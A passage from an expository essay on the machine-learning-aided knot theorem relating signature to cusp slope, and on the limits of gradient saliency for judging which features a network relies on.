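where each exponent was between 3 and 10 or between −10 and −3, and the whole block was repeated up to ten times. A pair of strands thus twists around itself at least three times before anything else happens. There were 11,756 examples with four strands, 13,217 with five and 10,897 with six. The authors kept the diagrams between 10 and 60 crossings so that SnapPy would not fail too often. They describe these knots as in no sense generic.

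A simpler construction shows how the conjecture can fail. It starts with a suitable knot in which three strands run side by side in the same direction, and gives the three strands $q$ full turns together. In each turn, every strand winds once around each of the three strands of a parallel copy of the knot. Correcting for this takes nine trips of the longitude around the meridian, so the slope changes by about 9 per turn. Twice the signature changes by about 8, so the gap between them grows roughly in proportion to $q$. The volume stays below a fixed limit however many turns there are, so no choice of $c_1$ and $c_2$ works for the whole family. With only two twisted strands, the slope and twice the signature both change by about 4 per turn, and the gap stays bounded.

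As $q$ grows, the complement gets narrower. A closed geodesic around the twisted strands becomes very short, and the injectivity radius can be no more than half its length. The theorem that replaced the conjecture uses exactly this quantity. There is a constant $c$ such that, for every hyperbolic knot $K$,

$$|2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)| \le c\,\frac{\mathrm{vol}(K)}{\mathrm{inj}(K)^3}.$$

Halving the injectivity radius makes the permitted gap eight times larger. In the three-strand family, the short geodesic's length shrinks roughly as $1/q^2$, so the bound grows roughly as $q^6$ while the gap grows only as $q$, which makes the bound very loose. Davies and colleagues report that the injectivity radius tends not to be very small in practice, even for knots of large volume. In their data, the constant $c$ has to be at least 0.23392, and they think it reasonable to conjecture that 0.3 is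 enough.

A second version of the theorem avoids the cube of the injectivity radius. Its bound is linear in the volume, like the one in the failed conjecture, but it corrects the slope for short geodesics that link the knot an odd number of times. This fits the earlier example, in which twisting three strands breaks the conjectured bound but twisting two does not.

The result has uses beyond predicting signatures. Together with the signature's lower bound on the genus $g$ of any surface that the knot bounds in the four-dimensional ball, the theorem gives

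$$g \ge \frac{1}{4}\left(|\mathrm{slope}(K)| - c\,\frac{\mathrm{vol}(K)}{\mathrm{inj}(K)^3}\right),$$

so the shape of a cusp in three dimensions limits the surfaces that can exist in four. The theorem also restricts Dehn surgery, an operation that removes a tube around the knot and glues it back differently: the signature helps control which surgeries produce a space without hyperbolic geometry. According to *Rigor with Machine Learning from Field Theory to the Poincaré Conjecture* (2024), a review, the theorem surprised some topologists because its two sides come from such different parts of the subject. Davies and colleagues published the full proof in the journal *Geometry & Topology* in August 2024.

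The theorem does not explain the 78%, though. For a knot with volume 20 and injectivity radius 0.5, and with $c$ = 0.3, it allows the slope and twice the signature to differ by up to 48, so the signature could be anywhere within 24 of half the slope. Rounding half the slope to the nearest even integer gives the signature only if the two differ by less than 1. The signature of a typical knot is evidently much closer to half the slope than the bound guarantees, and proving this would require a statement about random knots.

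### A short bar for a feature in the theorem

The injectivity radius was not among the three most salient features. Davies and colleagues call it one of the next most salient, and the short geodesics in the second version also scored fairly high. But the network trained on the cusp translations alone did just as well without it. A reader who looked for a theorem using only the top three features would have missed the injectivity radius.

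One reason is that the slope estimates the signature, while the volume and the injectivity radius only limit how wrong that estimate can be. A limit on the size of the error does little to help a network predict the signature unless the network also has information about the error's direction. Such a feature could lower the network's confidence about a knot without changing its answer.

Averaged saliency also depends on how the knots were sampled. It counts each knot once, so a rare family has almost no influence on it, whereas a proposed theorem about all knots is false if one family violates it. If the 35,870 braid knots had been added to the other 2.7 million, they would have made up about 1.3% of the total. A feature with a saliency score of 10 on every braid knot and 0 on all the others would then have averaged 0.13, less than a feature that scored 0.2 on every knot.

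The bound makes this worse because it depends on $1/\mathrm{inj}^3$, whose derivative, $-3/\mathrm{inj}^4$, is −3 at a radius of 1 and −30,000 at a radius of 0.1. If the possible error in the signature depends on the radius in a similar way, the effect is small for the ordinary knots that make up most of the datasets and very large for a few unusual ones. The SnapPy failures described earlier also left 5.2% of the census knots without an injectivity radius.

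Davies and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend deliberately changing the distribution, for example towards objects likely to break a hypothesis. In the knot project, somebody had to suspect that twisted braids would do so, since the saliency chart did not show this.

### Davis's objection

The paper appeared in *Nature* in December 2021 and received enthusiastic press coverage, including a headline about an AI that could create new theorems. Within days Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published a sceptical review, *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (Davis, 2021). He argues that the network played a small part in the knot result and that a conventional statistical analysis would probably have done the same job. He does not dispute the mathematics, and he assumes that the paper's account of how the network was used is accurate.

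Davis breaks the project into eleven steps, from choosing the invariants to proving the final inequality. He finds machine learning in only two of them, noticing that the signature is predictable and reducing the inputs to three. Training the network is a separate step on his own list, so three steps would be a fairer count. People chose the invariants, defined the slope, stated both conjectures, thought of the braids and wrote the proof. Non-AI software generated the knots and computed their invariants. Davis thinks this work was almost certainly more sophisticated than the network's. The network supplied a list of features but not the form of the relation.

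Davis also considers the problem a poor match for deep learning, which works best with thousands of low-level inputs, such as pixels, when no small subset determines the answer. The knot problem had twelve inputs, three of which mattered, along with a simple approximate formula and nearly three million examples. He would have used standard statistics or a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. He does not say this about the paper's other main result, on Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, where the inputs were large graphs.

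His last complaint is about the word "intuition" in the title. He writes that no teacher guides students' intuition by telling them that a pattern holds in a certain percentage of cases, mostly on the basis of features A, B and C, though he allows that such advice is "not to be sneezed at". He also points out that everyone on the project, including the mathematicians, had an interest in playing up the AI, because the AI had made the work famous.

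*Exploring the beauty of pure mathematics in novel ways* (2021), the announcement from DeepMind, which employed most of the authors, describes the discovery in very different terms. It states that DeepMind, using attribution, "guided Professor Lackenby to discover a new quantity". The two accounts agree on nearly every fact. Lackenby and his colleagues looked at λ and μ because the chart ranked them highest, and the chart did not contain the slope. Whether that counts as guidance depends mostly on how the word is defined.

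Whether simpler statistics would have found the same three features depends on which statistics are used. The simplest option is a table of correlations between the signature and each input. In a sample where mirror images are equally common, λ has no correlation with the signature, because every knot with a given λ and a positive signature has a mirror image with the same λ and the opposite signature. The same is true of the imaginary part of μ. A correlation table would therefore pick out the real part of μ and miss the other two features, as would a linear regression on the raw inputs.

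Methods that allow inputs to interact would do better. A regression that included products of features could detect that λ matters when multiplied by the real part of μ. A support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel would probably predict well too, but someone would still have to work out which inputs it was using. Brute force is also possible, because there are only 220 ways to choose three of the twelve features, and training a small model on each triple would reveal the best one. Saliency saved effort by finding that triple from a network the team had already trained, but other methods could have found it too.

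So Davis is probably right that the knot result didn't need a deep network, but "simple, conventional statistical methods" makes it sound easier than it was. The analyst would have had to look for interactions, or someone would have had to replace λ and μ in the table with their ratio λ/μ. An ordinary scatter plot would then have shown the linear trend, but a topologist would have had to think the ratio worth including before there was any sign that the cusp was related to the signature.

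### Replications and later work

The clearest test of how large a network the problem needs is in *KAN* (2024), a paper about a different architecture, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network. Each connection in such a network applies its own learned function of one variable, and each unit adds up what it receives. The paper describes one for the signature problem with 17 inputs, a single hidden unit and 14 outputs. This network therefore chooses among 14 signatures using only one number, the sum of 17 functions, one for each input. Its test accuracy was 81.6%.

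| Inputs | Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 25% |
| All geometric invariants | Network with three layers of 300 units | 78% |
| Re μ, Im μ and λ | Network of the same kind | As good as with all inputs |
| Natural slope | Linear model | 78% |
| 17 invariants | Kolmogorov–Arnold network with one hidden unit | 81.6% |

This supports Davis on the size of the model and also means that 78% was not the limit. The slope may hold everything the first network extracted, but the geometric invariants seem to contain somewhat more, assuming the two papers' test sets are comparable. The replication confirmed that μ matters most, but it ranked the real part first, whereas *KAN* reads the original chart as ranking the imaginary part higher.

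Craven, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants*, came close to the brute-force search. Using 53 invariants from KnotInfo, they trained a separate network for each of about 199,000 combinations of one, two or three inputs and one output. They then filtered the results for cases where several inputs together predicted an output that none could predict alone. They found few interesting cases, and most of those had an obvious explanation, such as one input giving the size of the output and another its sign. The slope relation needs three inputs at once, so it is unusual by this standard.

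Their search does not seem to have found the slope relation, possibly because the data lacked the necessary measurements. The cusp measurements they discuss are the lengths of the longitude and the meridian. These lengths do not determine which way the cusp leans, so no combination of them can give the slope or the sign of the signature.

They did find an unexpected link between the longitude length and several integer invariants. One is τ, which comes from knot Floer homology, a modern algebraic theory. Across 1.7 million knots, the average longitude length is 15.10 when τ is 0 and 31.92 when τ is 5. A network predicted the length from τ with 86.97% accuracy (100% minus the average relative error). Looking up the average length for each value of τ gave 86.89%. For another invariant, the genus of surfaces in ordinary three-dimensional space, the look-up table was slightly more accurate than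 the network, at 84.68% compared with 84.51%. Davis's objection applies in full here, because a table of averages predicted the length about as well as the network.

Craven and colleagues know of no theory behind this link, but the slope theorem may account for part of it. The meridian's length is at least 1, so the absolute value of the slope is at most λ. A knot with a large signature therefore has a long longitude, unless the theorem's error term is also large. For alternating knots, whose strands pass over and under in turn, τ is half the signature up to sign, so the same holds when τ is large. This argument about τ does not apply directly to the many knots in the data that are not alternating.

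The same paper calls the slope theorem perhaps the most impressive result so far in the machine learning of knots. It also states that a saliency map determined all four invariants in the inequality, which overstates the map's role. The slope was not among the inputs, and the injectivity radius was added only after the first conjecture had failed. Chen and Jiang are more careful in their 2026 account, where they treat the scores as indirect evidence from the model's behaviour, to be checked against knowledge of the subject. Their account still ends with the 2021 inequality.

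Other researchers have continued the broader programme. *Narrowing the Gap between Combinatorial and Hyperbolic Knot Invariants via Deep Learning* (2022) uses linear regression alongside neural networks to look for links between hyperbolic and combinatorial invariants, which is close to what Davis had asked for. *On the Learnability of Knot Invariants* (2025) compares how well networks predict different invariants from different descriptions of a knot, and examines whether networks trained on related invariants resemble one another. If they do, researchers might be able to find related invariants by comparing networks, without using one invariant to predict the other.

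## Why sensitivity is not the same as reliance

Davies and colleagues inferred from the knot chart that the network relied on λ and μ, then checked this by training a new network on those features alone. The chart led to a theorem partly because of this check. Without such a check, one might infer that the network relies on feature $i$ from its high averaged saliency alone. When there are many features to discard, it is just as tempting to infer from a short bar that the network does not rely on a feature. Both inferences can fail even if the network is accurate, the gradients are exact and the average covers millions of examples.

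Sensitivity is how much a network's output responds to a tiny change in a feature, while reliance is how much it responds to changes as large as the differences between actual objects, such as the difference in λ between two knots. A simple way to measure reliance is to replace a feature's value in one example with its value in another, leave the other features unchanged, and average the size of the change in output over many such swaps.

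### A tall bar for a feature that hardly matters

Suppose a trained network computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \tanh(10x_1) + 0.01\sin(1000x_2)$$

for examples spread evenly over the square where both features lie between −1 and 1. The first term is a smooth step from −1 to 1, and the second is a fast, shallow ripple. The derivatives of the output are $10/\cosh^2(10x_1)$ and $10\cos(1000x_2)$.

| Feature | Averaged saliency | Average change when examples swap values | Largest possible change |
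|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.0 | 0.99 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 6.4 | 0.008 | 0.02 |

The saliency chart ranks $x_2$ far above $x_1$, although the ripple in $x_2$ never raises or lowers the output by more than 0.01. Standardizing the features would not change this ranking, because both have the same mean and standard deviation.

The reason is easiest to see with one feature. If the examples are spread evenly over an interval from $a$ to $b$, the averaged saliency is

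$$\frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b |f'(x)|\,dx.$$

The integral is the *total variation* of $f$, which adds up every rise and fall of the output as $x$ crosses the interval, even if the output keeps returning to the same place. The step rises once, by 2, and dividing by the interval's length of 2 gives 1. The ripple goes through about 318 cycles, each with a total rise and fall of 0.04, so its total variation is about 12.7, or 6.4 after dividing by 2.

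For a function that only rises or only falls, the total variation is the difference between the highest and lowest outputs, so averaged saliency is a reasonable guide to reliance. It starts to mislead when the output rises and falls repeatedly, even if the ripple isn't extreme. A ripple with a height of 0.01 exceeds the step in total variation beyond about 50 cycles across the interval.

It is unclear how often networks trained on invariants contain such ripples. Gradient descent tends to struggle with functions that change a lot over short distances, as the parity example showed, so a network would be unlikely to learn a ripple of 318 cycles even if the data required one. But a network can also have small irregularities that the data don't require. In a network built from $\max(0,t)$ units, a slight zigzag from one linear region to the next can produce large gradients with little effect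 on predictions.

### Saturation

The same function shows that an output can depend strongly on an input even where the derivative is small. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is only 0.0018 at $x_1 = 0.5$, and it is below 0.01 at 58% of the examples. Yet the sign of $x_1$ almost entirely determines the output. At most examples the function is *saturated*, meaning that it has levelled off, so a small change in $x_1$ has almost no effect. The average derivative is still 1 because the few examples on the ramp near zero have derivatives of up to 10.

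With a steeper step, the average depends on which examples happen to be sampled. For $\tanh(1000x_1)$, nearly all of the rise happens between −0.003 and 0.003, which is 0.3% of the interval. A random sample of 100 examples misses this stretch about 74% of the time, and the averaged saliency is then usually close to 0 instead of the correct value of 1. If one example falls in the middle of the stretch, where the derivative is 1,000, the average is about 10.

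A network trained by regression to output an integer has to approximate a step function, and an exact step function is flat everywhere except at its jumps. For example, a function that rounded half the natural slope to the nearest even integer would depend entirely on λ and μ, but its gradient would be zero at almost every knot. Training can make this worse because the loss depends only on the outputs at the training examples. The ramps that approximate the jumps can therefore lie in the gaps between those examples, where nobody computes a gradient.

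A classifier avoids part of the problem because its class scores can vary smoothly while only the largest one decides the answer. (Scores based on the loss still vanish for examples that the network classifies correctly and confidently.) Flattening also preserves some information. Suppose the output is $s(g(\mathbf{x}))$, where $g$ is a smooth quantity such as the slope and $s$ is a staircase with slightly rounded corners. Then

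$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = s'(g(\mathbf{x}))\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}.$$

The factor $s'$ is the same for every feature, so the ratios between the features' scores at a given knot are the same as for $g$. But the average over knots mostly reflects those near a border between two signatures, where $s'$ is large. If the features matter in the same proportions elsewhere, the ranking is still right. This may be one reason the knot chart worked despite its integer target.

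### Inputs that cannot change slightly

A derivative measures the effect of a tiny change in the input, but whole numbers differ by at least 1. If a network receives only whole numbers, its output between them has no effect on its accuracy. The function $\sin(2\pi x)$ is 0 at every whole number, but its derivative there is about 6.28. The function $\sin^2(\pi x/2)$ is 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd ones, so adding 1 always changes the output, but its derivative is 0 at every whole number. Saliency would be high for the first function and zero for the second, even though only the second function's output depends on $x$ when $x$ is a whole number.

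*Learning 3-Manifold Triangulations* (Costantino, He and colleagues, 2024) applied gradient saliency to inputs of this sort. A 3-manifold is a space that looks like ordinary three-dimensional space near every point. Any compact 3-manifold can be triangulated, meaning built from finitely many tetrahedra glued along their faces. An *isomorphism signature* records the gluing as a string of characters from a 64-character alphabet. Two triangulations have the same signature exactly when they are the same up to relabelling. But each manifold has infinitely many triangulations, so the signature is not an invariant of the manifold. The known algorithms for deciding whether two triangulations give the same manifold have enormous worst-case running times.

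Costantino and colleagues trained networks to tell apart triangulations of two lens spaces, L(7,1) and L(7,2). These are different manifolds with the same homology and fundamental group, the invariants topologists would usually try first. Each triangulation's signature had 30 characters, which one-hot encoding turned into 30 × 64 = 1,920 inputs, 30 of them 1 and the rest 0. Accuracy averaged 0.705, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The researchers then averaged the gradients over the test data and over 100 training runs. Normalised scores were above $10^{-4}$ for 363 inputs and below $10^{-6}$ for most of the others. The high scores were concentrated near the end of the string, in the part that records how the corners of glued faces match up. The researchers concluded that the networks relied most on this part.

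The first character gives the number of tetrahedra, which was 10 in every example, so it could not help to distinguish the manifolds. It nevertheless had a non-zero saliency, which casts doubt on this reading. An input that is always 1 acts like a constant added to the next layer, and the network can be sensitive to it without getting any information from it.

The gap between high and low scores may have a similar explanation. Some characters never occur at some positions, so the corresponding inputs are always 0 and the data produce no gradient for their weights. Training also penalised large weights, which would have shrunk these towards zero. This would roughly account for the split, with characters that occur at a position scoring above $10^{-4}$ and those that don't scoring below $10^{-6}$. Costantino and colleagues point out that the pattern follows the encoding. The late characters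 may still be the useful ones, but averaging over 100 runs cannot settle this, because every run used the same encoding.

The gradients also measure the network's response to small input changes that no triangulation can produce. Replacing an *h* with an *i* changes one input from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, and the values in between do not encode a triangulation. Even the full replacement may not give a valid signature, because the other characters have to be consistent with the new one.

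### Comparing gradients between invariants

Gradient saliency has another use in *On the Learnability of Knot Invariants*, which compares networks instead of ranking features. Each knot was given to the networks as a braid word, a list of whole numbers saying which neighbouring strands cross and which one passes over. For each invariant and each test knot, the study differentiated the score of the predicted class with respect to every letter. It then measured how closely the gradient vectors $\mathbf{g}_i$ and $\mathbf{g}_j$ for two invariants point in the same direction,

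$$c_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{g}_i\cdot\mathbf{g}_j}{\|\mathbf{g}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{g}_j\|},$$

and averaged the result over the test knots. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Because only the direction counts, the comparison is unaffected by one network having larger gradients overall.

The similarity was strong among the signature, τ and the Rasmussen invariant $s$, and all three were similar to the genus of surfaces in the four-dimensional ball. The networks for these invariants also tended to misclassify the same knots. This is a useful check of the method but not much of a discovery, because $s$ was exactly 2τ for every knot in the data, so the networks for $s$ and τ were learning the same classes with different labels. The signature was $-s$ for about 95% of the knots.

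The comparison also included two invariants that the networks had largely failed to learn: the determinant and the Arf invariant, which is 0 or 1 with about equal frequency in the data. Neither was strongly similar to any other invariant. The study attributes this to the failed training, which is surely right, because the two are closely related. By a theorem of Levine, the Arf invariant is 0 exactly when the determinant leaves a remainder of 1 or 7 on division by 8. The Arf invariant can therefore be computed from the determinant, but the gradients show no strong sign of this. Low similarity is thus no evidence that two invariants are unrelated, especially when the networks cannot predict them.

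Like other discrete inputs, braid words cannot change by small amounts. A letter can be 2 or 3, but a word containing 2.001 describes no braid. The words also differ in length, so the study added zeros to make them all 73 letters long. The trefoil, the simplest knotted loop, has a three-letter word, so 70 of the 73 numbers in its gradient vector describe how the network would respond to slight changes in the padding. The gradients of two networks could match closely at the padding positions for reasons unrelated to knots.

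### Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad

Researchers have proposed several replacements for the plain gradient. *Integrated gradients* addresses saturation. It compares the input $\mathbf{x}$ with a reference input $\mathbf{x}'$, called the *baseline*, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between them:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\mathbf{x}' + \alpha(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

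Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input, so it includes a rise along the path even if the function is flat at the input. This lets it satisfy a common requirement for attribution methods, confusingly named *sensitivity(a)*, which plain gradients can violate. As *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) words it, if the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and have different predictions, that feature should receive a non-zero attribution. By the chain rule, the attributions from integrated gradients also add up to $f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}')$, a property called *completeness*.

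*SmoothGrad* addresses noisy gradients by adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the resulting gradients. For the ripple, the result depends heavily on whether the gradients keep their signs when averaged. The table shows the methods applied to the earlier function at $x_1 = x_2 = 0.5$, with both baseline values set to 0.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.0018 | −8.8 |
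| SmoothGrad, signed, noise 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.0 |
| SmoothGrad, absolute, noise 0.1 | 0.013 | 6.4 |
| SmoothGrad, signed, noise 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.9999 | −0.0047 |

Signed SmoothGrad removes the ripple from the saliency score because the ripple's positive and negative slopes cancel. Taking absolute values first prevents this cancellation, so the ripple keeps its full score. Neither version corrects for saturation unless the noise is strong enough to move inputs to the step. A standard deviation of 0.5 is enough, but it puts $x_1$ outside the range of the data in about 16% of the noisy inputs.

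Integrated gradients gives sensible answers for both features here, provided the integral is accurate. Sarpong and Commey report that implementations typically use between 20 and 300 steps. With 20 steps, each evaluated at its midpoint, the attribution for $x_2$ is 0.88 instead of −0.0047, because the steps are too far apart to follow the ripple. With 300 steps it is −0.0053. Checking completeness reveals the 20-step error with almost no extra computation, because the attributions add up to about 1.88 but the output differs from its baseline value by only 0.995.

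The choice of baseline is a harder problem. A black image may be a reasonable stand-in for "no information" in a photograph (though black pixels can be informative too), but knots have no equivalent. If the inputs are standardised, an all-zero baseline sets every invariant to its average, and there may be no knot with those values. The straight line from this baseline to a real knot passes through more such points, where training has not constrained the network. A variant called expected gradients averages over many baselines drawn from the training data. Each baseline is then a real knot, but the points between it and the input usually don't correspond to real knots.

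### What the sanity checks tested

A method could also produce convincing saliency maps that have little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) describe two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained image classifier's parameters with random ones, working back from the output layer towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the maps hardly change, they cannot explain what the original network learned.

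Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same maps after the parameters were randomized. The signs of the integrated gradients attributions changed almost at once, but their absolute values still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph. The formula multiplies each gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, so some of the input's structure appears in the map regardless of the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the parameter test with eight methods and found that every method that left the backpropagated gradients unmodified responded to it.

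Gradients do depend on what the network has learned, but a measure of reliance must do more than that. The function with the step and the ripple would easily pass the parameter test, because its gradients come from its parameters, but those gradients would still give the wrong ranking.

The label test is useful for mathematical data, where it takes only one more training run. For the lens spaces, it would mean randomly reassigning the labels L(7,1) and L(7,2), retraining the network, and recomputing the 1,920 scores. If the late characters still stood out, the pattern would come from the encoding rather than the topology. The same test on the knot table would show whether the tall bars for λ and μ disappear when the signatures are randomly reassigned among the knots.

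### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that completeness guarantees much less about the meaning of attributions than people assume. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and *linear*. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many subsets of the other features.

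The theorem concerns how the output for one example behaves when one feature changes by at most some amount δ. Its first condition is that the feature can vary continuously over a somewhat wider range, and that some of the baseline's values lie in that range but more than δ away from the example. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any given behaviour within δ of the example with piecewise linear behaviour further away. Networks of reasonable size with $\max(0,t)$ units satisfy the second condition when the given behaviour is itself piecewise linear.

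Under these conditions, take any two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", and any rule for telling them apart from the attribution alone. The rule's worst-case rates of correct answers satisfy

$$P(\text{says rising}\mid\text{rising}) + P(\text{says falling}\mid\text{falling}) \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin achieves a sum of exactly 1, so the rule has no better guarantee than a coin.

The idea of the proof is simple with one feature. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness makes the attribution equal to $f(1) - f(0)$. Suppose this is 2. The function may rise steadily from 0 to 2, or it may rise to 3 and then fall to 2. The attribution is the same, but increasing the feature from 1 raises the output in the first case and lowers it in the second. For any attribution and any behaviour near the input, there is a model that has both.

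This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether the attributions predicted how the output responded. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but not on the images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simpler. The tabular results are mildly encouraging for knot invariants, which are also tabular data.

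Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them. The same paper proves that the gradient reliably detects whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change, which means that gradients measure sensitivity. The theorem doesn't directly address reliance across a whole dataset either, since it concerns behaviour near a single example. It still implies that replacing the gradient with a complete method is not enough to make a ranking of invariants trustworthy.

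Some later summaries make the theorem broader than it is. Sarpong and Commey describe it as ruling out any attribution method with a small set of reasonable properties. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, say it shows that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although integrated gradients has both. (Their own theorem is about unstable rankings of correlated features, which is a separate problem.)

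Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, criticise the requirements themselves. For smooth models, they consider methods that are complete for a fixed baseline, add up when models are added, and give zero to a feature that never affects the output. They show that every such method equals the gradient at a chosen point multiplied by $\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}'$, plus a remainder. If the method also responds continuously to changes in the model, the remainder is at most a constant times the model's largest second derivative. For nearly linear models, the more elaborate methods therefore add little to the gradient. The bound allows the largest differences when the second derivative is large, which is also when the gradient is least reliable. For the function with the ripple, the largest second derivative is 10,000, so the bound barely limits how far a method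 can differ from the gradient.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose building attributions from simple pieces instead. One version averages the output over all values of the other features, leaving a function of one feature. This handles both the step and the ripple well, but it can miss features that matter only in combination. On knot data balanced between mirror images, positive and negative values of $a$ cancel, so the natural slope $\lambda a/(a^2+b^2)$ averages to zero for every λ, and this attribution would make λ look irrelevant.

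Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of deciding what one wants to know and then running the network on enough changed inputs to find out. They estimate that about 20,000 runs can show whether a network responds to changes of up to 5% in any of ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, assuming a limit on how sharply the network's output can change with its inputs. For a dozen knot invariants, trying 20 values of each feature on 1,000 knots takes 240,000 runs, which is little computation for a network of that size. However, many of the changed inputs would not correspond to any knot, because theorems tie the invariants to one another.

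### Saliency as a screening tool

A defender of saliency can accept all of this and reply that the chart only has to identify a few features worth a closer look, even if the ranking is wrong. If one of them turns out to be useless, the researcher has lost a retraining run or an afternoon with some scatter plots. Davies and colleagues used the chart this way, and their theorem does not depend on it.

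This is a good defence of the knot study. Its inputs were mostly continuous measurements, the network was small, and the relation it found was smooth apart from the rounding to integers, so the worst failures were unlikely. The defence is weaker for features with low saliency, because nobody follows them up. The next test soon exposes a false candidate, but a wrongly discarded feature may stay hidden until someone finds a counterexample, as happened with the injectivity radius.

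In the lens-space study, the gradients were the main evidence for what the networks relied on, and no one retrained the networks on the late characters alone. Until someone runs that test, the 363 inputs are candidates, and some may be included only because their characters occur in the data.

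## Why related invariants make saliency scores ambiguous

In the ripple and saturated step examples, the network had one gradient at each point, but that gradient was a poor guide to what the network relied on. Related features cause a different problem. Training could have produced another function that makes the same predictions for every knot or curve but has a different saliency chart, and no test on real objects can distinguish the two functions.

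Suppose some function $g$ of the features is zero on every example. If the features include the area of the cusp's torus, $g$ could be that area minus λ times the imaginary part of μ. Let $f$ be the trained network, $c$ any number, and

$$\tilde f(\mathbf{x}) = f(\mathbf{x}) + c\,g(\mathbf{x}).$$

On every example the added term is $c \times 0$, so $\tilde f$ and $f$ have the same predictions, the same loss and the same held-out accuracy. Their gradients differ:

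$$\nabla \tilde f = \nabla f + c\,\nabla g,$$

and $\nabla g$ is usually not zero where $g$ is. If $g$ changes with feature $i$, one choice of $c$ gives that feature a score of 0 at a given example and another gives it a score of 1,000. Since $c$ may also vary from one example to the next, averaging over a dataset doesn't help. Loss-based scores change too, because they multiply these gradients by a factor that depends only on the prediction and the correct answer.

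Part of the gradient is the same for both functions. If $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{v}$ are two nearby examples, $g$ is zero at both, so its derivative in the direction $\mathbf{v}$ is approximately zero, and adding $c\,g$ barely changes the gradient in that direction. The data therefore determine the gradient only along directions in which they vary. A saliency score usually concerns some other direction. The score for λ measures the effect of changing λ while the area and the imaginary part of μ stay fixed, and no two knots differ in that way.

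Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove the general version in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. If the examples lie on a smooth $d$-dimensional surface in a space of $D$ features, then for any smooth classifier and any smooth choice of gradient in the remaining $D-d$ directions, there is another classifier that has that gradient and agrees with the first on the whole surface. They describe the gradient components in those directions as "essentially chosen at random" in ordinary training.

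The relation need not be exact. If $g$ is never more than 0.001 from zero on the data, adding $10g$ to the network's output changes it by at most 0.01 there but adds $10\nabla g$ to its gradient. A classifier gives the same answers as long as these changes don't alter which class score is largest.

### Four formulas for the faces of a polyhedron

In some polyhedra, such as the cube and the tetrahedron, exactly three edges meet at each vertex. Counting three edges at every vertex counts each edge twice, once at each end, so $3V = 2E$, where $V$ and $E$ are the numbers of vertices and edges. For these polyhedra, Euler's formula is therefore one of infinitely many correct formulas for the number of faces.

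| Number of faces | Derivative for $V$ | Derivative for $E$ |
|---|---|---|
| $E - V + 2$ | −1 | 1 |
| $V/2 + 2$ | 1/2 | 0 |
| $E/3 + 2$ | 0 | 1/3 |
| $2V/13 + 3E/13 + 2$ | 2/13 | 3/13 |

All four formulas give 6 for a cube. The two features rank equally in the first, the edges are irrelevant in the second, and the vertices are irrelevant in the third. Adding multiples of $2E - 3V$ to any of the formulas produces the others. They all have the same derivative along the data, where two more vertices always come with three more edges and one more face. The fourth is the *minimum-norm* solution, meaning that the sum of its squared coefficients is the smallest.

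These formulas all fit the data, so the training procedure determines which one the model learns. Suppose we fit $aV + bE + k$ by gradient descent on the squared error. For each polyhedron, the derivative of the error with respect to $(a, b)$ is a multiple of $(V, E)$, which is a multiple of (2, 3). Every step therefore moves $(a, b)$ along that direction. Starting from (0, 0), the model can reach only multiples of (2, 3), and the only one that fits is (2/13, 3/13), which ranks edges first. Starting from (0.3, 0.1), it ends at about (0.32, 0.12), which ranks vertices first.

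Scaling the inputs also changes which function the model learns, whereas the earlier change of units altered the scores of a fixed function. After standardisation, $V$ and $E$ are identical columns of numbers, so gradient descent from zero divides the weight equally between them. In the original units, the coefficients are 1/4 for $V$ and 1/6 for $E$. Vertices therefore rank first again, although edges rank first when the model is trained on the raw features from the same starting point.

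Error bars can fail to show this ambiguity. Ten runs on the raw features, all started from zero, end at exactly the same coefficients, so their confidence interval has zero width. The same happens with ten runs on the standardised features, but the coefficients are different. Large random starting weights would widen the error bars, but many training recipes start with small weights or penalise large ones, which pulls every run towards the same solution. The error bars on the knot chart cannot rule out that its runs were pulled together in this way.

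### How much of the gradient is free

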